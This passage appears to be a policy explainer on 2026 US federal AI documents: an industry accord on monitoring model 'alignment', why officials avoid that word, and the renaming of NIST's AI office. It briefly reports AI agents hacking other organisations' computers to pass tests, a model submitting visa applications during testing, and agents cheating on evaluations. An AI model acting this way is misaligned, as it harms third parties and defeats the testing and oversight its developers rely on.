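The accord begins by making each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and for earning people's trust, which restores two ideas missing from the June order. The next sentence, in the text printed by The Western Journal, calls for processes and controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended", which is the closest the accord comes to explaining alignment. It doesn't specify whose intentions count, though the natural reading is the company's.

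Four "layers of controls and audits" follow.

**Internal controls.** Each company promises to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and use. The accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas to watch. Each company must also ensure that none of its models hacks or gets into technical systems "in unintended ways".

The accord does not define "alignment", and its list of areas makes the meaning less clear. Two companies could both claim to have kept the promise after testing for different things. One could give its model 1,000 requests for help with nerve agents and malware, find that it refuses 995 of them, and report that the model is well aligned, although this test measures protection against misuse. The other could test whether its model hides its actions from the people supervising it, which is much closer to what alignment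 researchers worry about.

The clause on hacking is firmer than the one on alignment, which requires a company to monitor alignment but not to act on what it finds. Under the hacking clause, a company must *ensure* that its models do not hack in unintended ways. The word "unintended" leaves room for security firms that use a model to attack their own networks, but the programming agent would clearly be in breach.

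The companies promise to monitor models during "training and deployment", which leaves out testing, when most of the summer's incidents happened. They presumably meant to include it, and the promise on hacking can be read as applying at all times, but a company's lawyer could still argue that the monitoring promise doesn't cover testing.

**An internal team.** A team inside the company checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.

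**An external auditor or evaluator** assesses the same thing. This check covers the company's controls, in the auditor's sense of the word, and not the model. Suppose a company's control is to review one in every hundred of its agents' network logs. If the auditor confirms that staff do this, the control passes. If an agent then breaks into a computer and its log is among the other 99, the control has still worked as designed. Auditors normally ask whether a control is well designed before they ask whether it works, but the second question is the only one the accord clearly requires them to ask. An "evaluator" might go further and test the model itself.

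An independent board committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of the four layers includes reporting to the government or the public.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard points out that there is currently no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor.

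| Danger | The June 2026 order | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses a model to hack | Benchmark, early access, prosecution | Company controls on cybersecurity |
| A person uses a model to make biological or chemical weapons | Not mentioned | Company controls |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though the list of areas is open |
| A model hacks without being asked | Not mentioned; the benchmark measures the skill | Companies promise to prevent it |
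| A model departs from its developer's intent in other ways | Not mentioned | Companies promise to monitor "alignment" |
| A model deceives its overseers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but "alignment" could include it |
| Adversaries steal AI technology | Named in the statement of policy | Not mentioned |

The accord may not be the only federal document of 2026 to use "alignment" in something like the researchers' sense. The AI strategy memorandum that the War Department (since September 2025 a secondary name for the Department of Defense) issued in January reportedly mentions "imperfect alignment". This is unlikely to be ordinary legal drafting, because officials who write "in alignment with this policy" are asking for full consistency. If the phrase describes AI systems, it treats alignment as a matter of degree, as researchers do, and raises the question of how large a gap between a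 commander's intent and a system's behaviour the military should tolerate. It could instead refer to offices whose plans do not quite match.

### Who wrote it

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, seems to have written the first draft of the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Zuckerberg's conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. The two sat next to each other and discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump.

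*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. All five are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. None of the accounts identifies who added the word "alignment", but an AI company is more likely to have done so than the White House, because earlier federal documents rarely used the word.

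The heads of Microsoft and AMD, and the founder of Amazon, went to the White House meeting, but their companies did not sign.

### What has happened since

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). By then it had also taken its first "action", as *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls it. This followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Submitting the forms could easily count as accessing a technical system in an unintended way, even though it is not hacking.

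The accord itself had no timetable until December 3, when members of the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. The White House announced these dates afterwards:

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards for them | January 31, 2027 |
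| Internal team | Form it | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and have stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Auditors are due to start work before those standards exist, so the first audits may be hard to compare. Accounting firms are already interested in the subject. In November EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a guide for company directors, under the heading of assurance, the industry's term for this kind of checking.

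The White House used "alignment" again in its December statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes. The controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The accord used "unintended" instead of "unexpected". If a company knows from testing that its agent breaks into other computers in 30 of 1,000 runs, the next break-in will be unintended but hardly unexpected. The change was probably loose paraphrasing, but a company that took the new wording literally would have less to prevent.

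The meeting also covered a danger that neither the order nor the accord names. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on the security of encryption. Officials and the companies repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

### A real shift or company language?

The main argument for calling the accord a shift is that it names a danger the June order and the 2025 Action Plan both left out, which is that an American company's model might attack someone's computer when nobody wanted it to. The president signed the accord even though he had called for dominance in AI and opposes new rules for it. The promise covers training as well as release, so companies are supposed to look for problems before they have a product to sell. The members of a board committee also have a duty to read the results, which makes it harder for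 executives to ignore a warning from their own staff.

The December dates also make it easier to hold companies to the accord. In early October, a company could answer any complaint by saying that the accord had no deadline. From January 1, 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. A company that falsely claims to have these controls could perhaps also face action under ordinary laws against misleading customers or investors, although the accord itself creates no penalty.

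The case against the accord concerns who wrote it and who will enforce it. If the reporting is right, the head of a company that the accord covers drafted it after a conversation about regulation. Its wording reads like a product guarantee, with technology that "behaves as intended" and controls "operating as intended", and Zuckerberg wrote in his own post that he hopes it "will work as intended". Companies already ran their own safety tests before September, so some may have to change very little.

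No official can fine a company that misses a deadline. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) finds the accord unclear about the consequences of breaking it, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a December Semafor report that still calls it "nonbinding". Its signatories disagree about what it is for. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, in Basu's account, treated the work as finished.

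The September accord names more dangers than the June order but gives the government a smaller role in dealing with them. Under the order, government testers can examine a model, whereas under the accord the company chooses and pays the examiner. Crowell & Moring thinks the White House "apparently went in the other direction" between June and September, from official scrutiny of models to self-policing. That slightly overstates the change, because the June review was also voluntary and the accord did not repeal it.

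The critics have the better case on enforcement, while the supporters have the better case on vocabulary. The processes that companies are due to announce by December 31 will be better evidence than the accord of how seriously they take "alignment". A company that takes it seriously will have to define the term, explain how it measures alignment, and state what result would make it stop training or withdraw a model. If the documents describe only how often a model refuses dangerous requests, using the word will have made very little difference.

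## Why do federal documents mostly avoid the word "alignment"?

In September 2026, six companies promised to monitor the "alignment" of their models. Federal drafters had been describing much the same problem in other words for three years. The 2023 order covers models that evade "human control", the 2024 memorandum mentions "unintended behavior", and the 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for "steerable" systems.

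The table compares five of the main documents. It leaves out "align" in its ordinary sense, as in the Action Plan's heading "Align Protection Measures Globally". The figures for the June 2026 order are counts of whole words, including those in its title. The other cells show where or how a word is used.

| Document | Alignment (technical sense) | Safe, safety | Secure, security | Trustworthy | Robust | Control |
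|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | Not in its definition of dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, of evaluations | Yes, "human control" |
| The 2024 memorandum | Not in its definition of AI safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the military sense |
| The Action Plan | Borderline: Chinese models' opinions | In none of its 30 headings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The June 2026 order | 0 | 0 | 3 and 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
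| The accord | Yes | Yes | In "cybersecurity" and "biosecurity" | "Builds trust" | Yes, of company controls | Yes, internal controls |

The June 2026 order has the narrowest vocabulary of the five. In the Federal Register text, eight of its twelve uses of "security" are in names such as the National Security Agency.

Counts would be less useful for the other documents, because some of these words have several meanings. The 2023 order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". "Robust" here means that the tests should be thorough, not that AI systems should withstand attack, and the accord uses the word in the same sense to describe a company's controls. Three headings in the White House's Action Plan contain "control", but two of those concern export controls.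 Six of the plan's headings contain "secure" or "security", counting "cybersecurity" and "biosecurity".

### What the drafters have said

Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025 as a senior policy adviser. In The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), he said his main work was "to play a role in the drafting" of the Action Plan and related policies, including the executive orders Trump signed with it. On a Lawfare podcast recorded as he left government, he said the job heavily involved "leading the drafting". 80,000 Hours, which also interviewed him, calls him the plan's "main staff writer".

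Ball knew about alignment, so unfamiliarity with the term does not explain why he wrote "control" instead. Around the start of 2024, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he wrote to the podcast's host about an apparent contradiction at OpenAI. The company planned to rely on automated alignment researchers for safety, but its framework treated model autonomy as a leading source of catastrophic risk.

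But Ball could not write whatever he liked. He told Statecraft that his office had "no formal power" and controlled no budget, so he needed other offices to go along with the plan, and three senior officials signed it. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he has an interest in how people judge his work in government.

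Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House special adviser for AI, has described the 2023 order as broad in scope and light in touch. In those remarks he explained what the administration wanted to cover, but not why the drafters preferred "safe" to "aligned".

The explanations below rest mostly on the wording of the documents, which is weak evidence of motive. "Alignment" would be missing whether a drafter never thought of it, preferred a plainer word or lost an argument with another office. An early draft with the word crossed out would be much stronger evidence.

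Officials also choose words more loosely than close readers tend to assume. In the June 2026 order, the White House promises to deploy "the best and most secure technology". The matching sentence of the order's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has "the best and safest tech", so the White House was not avoiding the word "safe". Klare saw the order as one of two signs of a more cautious approach to AI, though it contains neither "safe" nor "control".

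Some writers outside government also avoid the word "alignment". Crowell & Moring left it out when summarising the accord's first promise. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* changed "capabilities and alignment" to "capabilities and behavior". Bloomberg's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) referred to "unintended actions by AI models". All three probably avoided the term because their readers might not know it. White House drafters write for many of the same readers and may have had no other reason to avoid it.

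### No agreed test or standard

One possible explanation is that there is no agreed way to measure alignment. If the June order had told companies to report every model that was "not aligned", officials could not have checked whether a company had complied. If this is the reason, we would expect documents that impose duties to avoid the word "alignment" and use terms that are easier to test.

The June order fits this explanation well because it sorts models by their cyber capabilities, which evaluators can measure with a benchmark. The accord is also consistent with it, because companies can more easily promise something vague when no official will enforce the promise. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document does not set detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

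However, drafters have often used other terms that nobody knew how to test. In 2023 there was no agreed test for the evasion of human control, and NIST sets no pass marks for any of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. This explanation fits the Action Plan less well, because the plan imposes no duties of its own. The Action Plan could have called for breakthroughs in alignment without creating any legal problem, and the lack of a good measure would even have been a reason to fund the research.

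The explanation is more convincing if the obstacle was the lack of an official definition, because a drafter would have had to get other agencies to agree to a new one. But drafters do not always define their terms. Biden's 2024 memorandum does not define "trustworthiness", and the Action Plan does not define interpretability, control or robustness.

### Aligned with whom?

An AI system can do what its developer wants and still act against its user's wishes, or satisfy both and break the law. Officials who call for "alignment" may have to state whose intentions count, and any answer will displease some people. If this is why officials avoid the word, they should be more willing to use it once they have settled on a standard.

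Two of the exceptions fit this explanation. The Action Plan's passage on Chinese models uses the phrase "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". OMB's December 2025 memorandum on buying language models directs agencies to check the alignment of some free models with its two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In both cases, models are compared with a set of opinions or rules for answers, so officials could use the word without deciding whose goals an AI agent should pursue.

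The accord fits less well, because it promises to monitor alignment without specifying with whom or what. The companies presumably meant their own intentions. But according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a later line says the controls should also reassure customers and the public. Companies, customers and the public often want different things. For example, a company might intend its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, while a customer wants a quick answer and a parent wants their child to go to bed.

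Other terms also leave open whose intentions an AI system should follow. The 2023 order calls for AI systems that "function as intended", but intended by whom? "Human control" does not identify the human either. Suppose a company sells a hospital an AI system and secretly instructs it to recommend the company's own blood tests. If the system obeys, it is under human control, but the company controls it rather than the doctors using it.

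If drafters avoided "alignment" to escape this disagreement, they only made it less obvious. That could still have helped them, since several offices have to approve the text and a less obvious disagreement is easier to leave unresolved. But this is a guess about how officials negotiate, and the finished documents do not show whether anyone raised the question.

### A focus on misuse and foreign adversaries

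Drafters who worry mainly about criminals and foreign governments have little need for a word about a system's goals. If this is the reason, "alignment" should appear in documents about what a system might do by itself but not in documents about hostile people.

The June 2026 order is the clearest example of the first kind. It deals with people who attack computers or steal technology, so its drafters had nothing to describe as misalignment. The accord does use the word, and it also includes a promise about models that hack "in unintended ways".

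But this explanation does not account for Biden's documents, whose drafters were interested in dangers from the system itself and described them using other terms. His 2024 memorandum warns that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections, and directs officials to test models for "system autonomy". The 2023 order covers models that evade human control.

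The way these documents classify dangers may have made "alignment" seem unnecessary. The 2024 memorandum twice pairs "misuse" with "accidents", a natural division for aircraft or power stations. Misalignment does not fit this division well, because an accident usually suggests that something broke or someone made a mistake. The agent that broke into another organisation's computer to pass its programming test was working effectively, but towards something its company did not want.

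The memorandum's definition of AI safety partly deals with this by listing "unintended behavior" separately from accidents. Most officials would understand that phrase without explanation. In NSPM-11, drafters also cared about how a system behaves and used their own term for it, "steerable". A focus on misuse can explain why the June order ignores the subject, but not why documents that address it use different words.

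### Association with one camp

The word may also have put off some officials because of who uses it. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development because they fear human extinction. According to Eastland, these ties had threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump. Trump had dismissed doomsday fears about AI as "a hoax", and David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

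Sacks was one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan. Ball might have avoided "alignment" to make the plan easier for Sacks to accept, but this is speculation. Eastland's report is about which groups should evaluate models, and officials can distrust a group without objecting to its vocabulary.

The word's associations do not seem to be the main reason federal documents mostly avoid it. Biden's officials had no obvious reason to fear offending Sacks, yet the definitions in their documents describe unintended behaviour and the evasion of control without using "alignment". If associations were the main reason, Trump's drafters should also have avoided related terms, but a heading in the Action Plan includes "interpretability" and "control", both of which alignment researchers study. DARPA's report on the resulting research programme also discusses "internal misalignment".

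The accord is even better evidence, because Trump signed a document that includes "alignment" and also calls for outside evaluators. A supporter of this explanation could argue that the accord shows what Trump would accept rather than what his staff would write, since Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft. But administration officials reportedly helped shape the text, and they could have replaced "alignment" with "behavior", as the Cato Institute did, without changing the sentence much. The White House also used the word in its own statement in December, so there was no general ban on it by then, though some officials may still have disliked it.

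The word "alignment" may also have been politically risky for a drafter in July 2025 but useful to the White House by September 2026. Eastland reports that the public had grown more worried about AI after a series of hacks by OpenAI agents, and that more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who back stricter rules on AI. This change would explain why the accord uses the word and the Action Plan's item on interpretability and control doesn't, but Biden's documents would still need a different explanation.

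### Wording inherited from earlier drafts

Drafters often reuse old wording, especially when other offices have already approved it. If this is why "alignment" is rare, the same wording should recur across documents, and unfamiliar words should appear more often when someone new writes the first draft.

The Biden documents reused earlier wording. The 2023 order took "safe, secure, and trustworthy" from the promises AI companies made that July. The 2024 memorandum opens by stating that it fulfils a directive in the 2023 order, then says the United States should lead the development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Drafters carrying out an existing policy had good reason to keep its terms, which did not include "alignment".

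The Action Plan also reused more earlier language than its criticism of Biden might suggest. Its introduction still calls for "trustworthy" AI tools, and all three words in "interpretability, control, and robustness" had been in a federal statute since the 2020 Act. Ball's way of working may have encouraged this. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that while drafting the plan he might ask for "a comprehensive menu of every statutory lever", and someone who starts from what existing laws allow is likely to pick up some of their vocabulary.

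He may also have picked up ideas and wording from outside groups. The Federation of American Scientists saw proposals in the plan that "echo" earlier ones, but the resemblance does not show who supplied a particular word, and people can arrive at the same proposal independently.

The head of an AI company reportedly wrote the accord's first draft. "Alignment" is an ordinary technical term at such a company, and he was not updating an earlier federal text. Of the exceptions, this is the one inheritance explains best.

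The June 2026 order is the main problem for this explanation. Its drafters could have reused "safe", "trustworthy", "robust" or "control", but the order contains none of these words. Its narrow subject, defending computer systems against attack, explains their absence better than inheritance does. Inheritance also explains only why later drafters had little reason to add "alignment", not why the earliest ones left it out.

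Of the five explanations, inheritance accounts for the Biden documents, the Action Plan and the accord reasonably well, and the focus on misuse accounts for the June order. The lack of a test and the question of whose intentions count may have discouraged drafters from adding the word, but they used other terms with the same problems. The political explanation is the weakest, because it doesn't account for the Biden documents and the accord contradicts its strongest version.

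All of this is inferred from the texts, but the White House does sometimes explain its choice of words. When Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", the stated aim, quoted by Crowell & Moring, was to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". That may not be the whole reason for the change.

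## Does a change of words change what agencies do?

A small office in the Commerce Department has had three names in three years. It was first the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the first change as part of a reform of the office. The second followed from Trump's order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. If new names change what agencies do, the office's work should have changed both times.

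### Why Lutnick dropped "safety"

The Commerce Department describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, from the engineering society ASME, quotes the complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

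It is hard to tell which standards it meant. AISI's tests and guidance were voluntary, and its work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had little to do with censorship.

On May 29, 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word "safety". The final name dropped it, so either the plan changed or the report was wrong.

In March 2025, before the institute's name changed, Wired reported that NIST had cut "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the research agreement for members of the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advise on measurement. This could matter more than the new name, because a research agreement describes the work that members are supposed to do. But NIST has released so little about the consortium's meetings and results that outsiders can't tell whether any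 member dropped a project.

In May 2026, NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, and NIST asked them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST said the new scope focused on innovation and adoption, but one of the six new task groups covers "risks and impacts" and another covers bias in generative tools, so researchers who had worked on fairness might find a place there.

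### The office before and after

| | As AISI | As CAISI and CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers to test for | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Other duties | Consider privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate | Assess foreign models; resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |
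| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Companies with testing agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Models in published evaluations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | Chinese models, some with American ones for comparison |

The institute's mandate did change. Biden's 2024 memorandum asked it to test models for "system autonomy", meaning whether they could act on their own. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current mandate, which has no counterpart to that request. The Congressional Research Service gives "encoding alignment with human values" as an example of the AI safety concerns that have given way to security, but Biden had never asked the institute to do that.

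"Demonstrable" is an awkward word for dangers from a model's own behaviour. An evaluator can demonstrate that a model writes working malware by asking it to. A tendency to deceive evaluators is much harder to demonstrate, because evaluators have no evidence of it if the model deceives them well. Still, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems by the autumn of 2026, so unrequested hacking would count as demonstrable even on a strict reading.

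The office has worked on behaviour of this kind. Its research blog has a post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a title that fairly describes what the programming agent did. NIST has also published guidance on preparing for incidents while companies train and evaluate models, the stage at which most of the summer's break-ins happened. The office didn't need "safety" in its name for either project. Both fit a little awkwardly with the focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March, though work on cheating agents would presumably come under one of them, secure deployment. The others were adoption, the international environment, competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

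### Money, staff and testing agreements

Axios suggested in May 2025 that resources would be a key indicator of how much the administration cared about "AI safety and leadership". By that measure, little has changed. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, which is a wiki and not the best source, gives AISI's initial budget as $10 million in March 2024. The office still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

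The office's workload has grown while its funding has stayed the same. On May 5, 2026, it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

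The office signed up more companies after June 2025, although someone judging by its name alone would have expected it to test American models less. NIST also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. The new terms may have narrowed what evaluators look for, but it is impossible to tell without the texts.

The office's larger problem is keeping a director. Officials hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The Associated Press reports other departures as well. The office negotiates with five of the world's most powerful AI companies, and it would struggle to do so with this much turnover under any name.

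### Why the reports stopped

AISI published its findings on two American models before Biden left office. After it was renamed CAISI, the office published at least five reports on models from Chinese companies, but it has not published comparable reports on most of the models it covered in its 40 evaluations. This is partly because of AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which predate the renaming and, the Congressional Research Service notes, never provided for public transparency about the tests.

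Then the office stopped publishing reports, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the office more money and support. Neither renaming explains the stop, because the office published for more than a year as CAISI and stopped before it became CAISSI.

In October the office and the company Scale AI released a test called DualChem, so the Associated Press's statement that the office "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The partnership began in February 2025, when the office was still AISI, and has lasted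 through all three of the office's names.

In November the office also released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22. "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. Biden's 2023 order had relied on this idea without saying how to measure it. The office therefore still tells the public how to test models, but it no longer publishes how particular models did.

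Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, while others think closer contact with Trump might bring more attention and money. Both are possible, and either would affect the work far more than a change of name. An official who can hold back an evaluation of an American model can influence what the public learns.

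### What the renaming order covers

Trump signed the renaming order, Executive Order 14434, on September 29, 2026. The text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and "other non-statutory documents". Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. More unusually, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting.

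The order defines "Super Intelligence" the way 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) already defines "artificial intelligence", so existing AI systems qualify without becoming more capable. For example, a model that ranks disability claims by their likelihood of success counted as AI on September 28 and now counts as Super Intelligence.

The White House says the new name reflects what the technology can do. In a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, it objects that "artificial intelligence" implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence". Trump said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." He had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word makes the technology "sound fake".

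Hindustan Times instead says the administration chose the name to improve the technology's reputation, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community. The way Trump chose the name fits this account, because he started with a list of flattering adjectives, which someone looking for an accurate technical category would not usually do. On September 19 he invited his followers on social media to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, and three days later he announced a fourth option.

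### The older meaning of "superintelligence"

Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean something else, which TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* describes as a hypothetical AI that significantly exceeds human capabilities in many ways. That meaning had begun to weaken before Trump adopted the word. In *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants debated whether to defend the strong meaning or switch to a more specific term, because people were applying the word to systems that match humans only at some tasks. One argued that Superman is "in a different category" from the strongest human, not just slightly stronger.

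The difference would matter if Congress required every operator of a "super intelligence" to prove that people could shut it down. The rule would cover an agency's spam filter under the order's definition, but under the researchers' definition it might not cover any system yet in use, and companies would argue about when it began to apply. The Action Plan drew criticism for not discussing superintelligence, and federal websites now use the word constantly, nearly always to mean ordinary AI.

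### How agencies complied

NIST edited its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. It also posted a notice that it was working to update its communications "as directed". The agency promoted "trustworthy and responsible AI" a year earlier and now promotes "trustworthy and responsible super intelligence technologies". NIST has kept the word "trustworthy" through both renamings, partly because a statute requires it to work on trustworthiness.

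Compliance is incomplete, and probably has to be. NIST explains on its computer security site that many of its earlier publications use "the related term 'artificial intelligence (AI)'". The order seems to forbid this kind of acknowledgement, but without it a reader might not find the 2023 risk framework.

The office's change from CAISI to CAISSI was almost entirely a change of wording. The opening sentence of its mission is the same as before, except that "SI systems" has replaced "AI systems". The old version is still on Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* partner page.

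NASA went further, with a four-phase plan that runs into December, which Space.com obtained for *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026). Staff must write "generative SI" and may not use transitional phrases such as "formerly known as AI", though "machine learning" and "chatbot" are still allowed. NASA expects one planned technical update, "a breaking change", to disrupt existing software connections. An employee objected at an internal meeting that the two terms "have two different meanings" and that the change would confuse people.

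The Food and Drug Administration adopted the terms on November 16 and made clear that companies submitting information to it had no new obligations.

### The threat to make everyone say it

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order binds only the executive branch and carries no penalty. Trump has gone further in his posts. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On November 28, annoyed with a Fox News presenter, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory.

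The SEC had announced no such rule by the end of November. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that staff could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but that a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also sue, arguing that the government was compelling their speech. On December 3 the SEC's chief accountant published a statement on the "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The statement's title uses Trump's term but does not require companies to do the same.

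Much of the criticism has concerned free speech, and some came from Trump's own side. The former Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene posted "Artificial Intelligence" five times in a row. Billy Binion of the magazine Reason, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, saw little difference between this and the language policing that people criticise in progressives.

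The objection is weak against the order, since a government can choose the words its officials use at work, but much stronger against a rule for companies. Such a rule would also fit badly with the SEC's job of protecting investors, because a company that sells a simple scoring formula would have to tell them that its product runs on super intelligence.

### The missing definition and the new Congress

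The part of the order most likely to have legal effects gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days to send Trump draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that "reflects the capabilities" the order praises. He also had to assess whether the new definition should replace the statutory one, and propose matching changes to other laws.

The deadline was November 28, the day Trump posted about the Fox News presenter. By early December there was no public sign that Kratsios had sent the proposal, but he may have sent it anyway, since the order does not require anyone to publish it.

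Changing the definition of AI could have larger effects than changing the name. Contracts, grants and reporting rules rely on the current definition, as Mondaq points out, and so does NIST's legal duty to work on trustworthy AI. If Congress limited the definition to systems that go beyond "imitating or automating" human intelligence, laws that now cover the model that ranks disability claims might no longer apply to it. A broader definition could cover software that nobody regulates as AI today.

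Only Congress can make that change, and the November elections made Congress less likely to do so on Trump's terms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January, Trump will need Democratic votes to enact his own definition.

Democrats could write a different one, but they too would need votes from the other party, because they are four short of the 60 that most Senate bills need. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. An override is difficult, but the definition of AI that the renaming order relies on became law over Trump's veto in January 2021.

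Democrats may also prefer to focus on legal duties rather than terminology. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Those provisions would need to define the systems they cover, but the term used for those systems would hardly matter. Meanwhile, members of both parties in the House have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose name includes "AI Safety", a phrase the executive branch has dropped.

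### Where the labels did have effects

NASA staff are spending months on renaming, and the agency expects it to break some of its software connections. Renaming also makes federal work on the subject harder to trace. A student who searches for "AI uplift" could easily miss a NIST draft on "SI-driven uplift".

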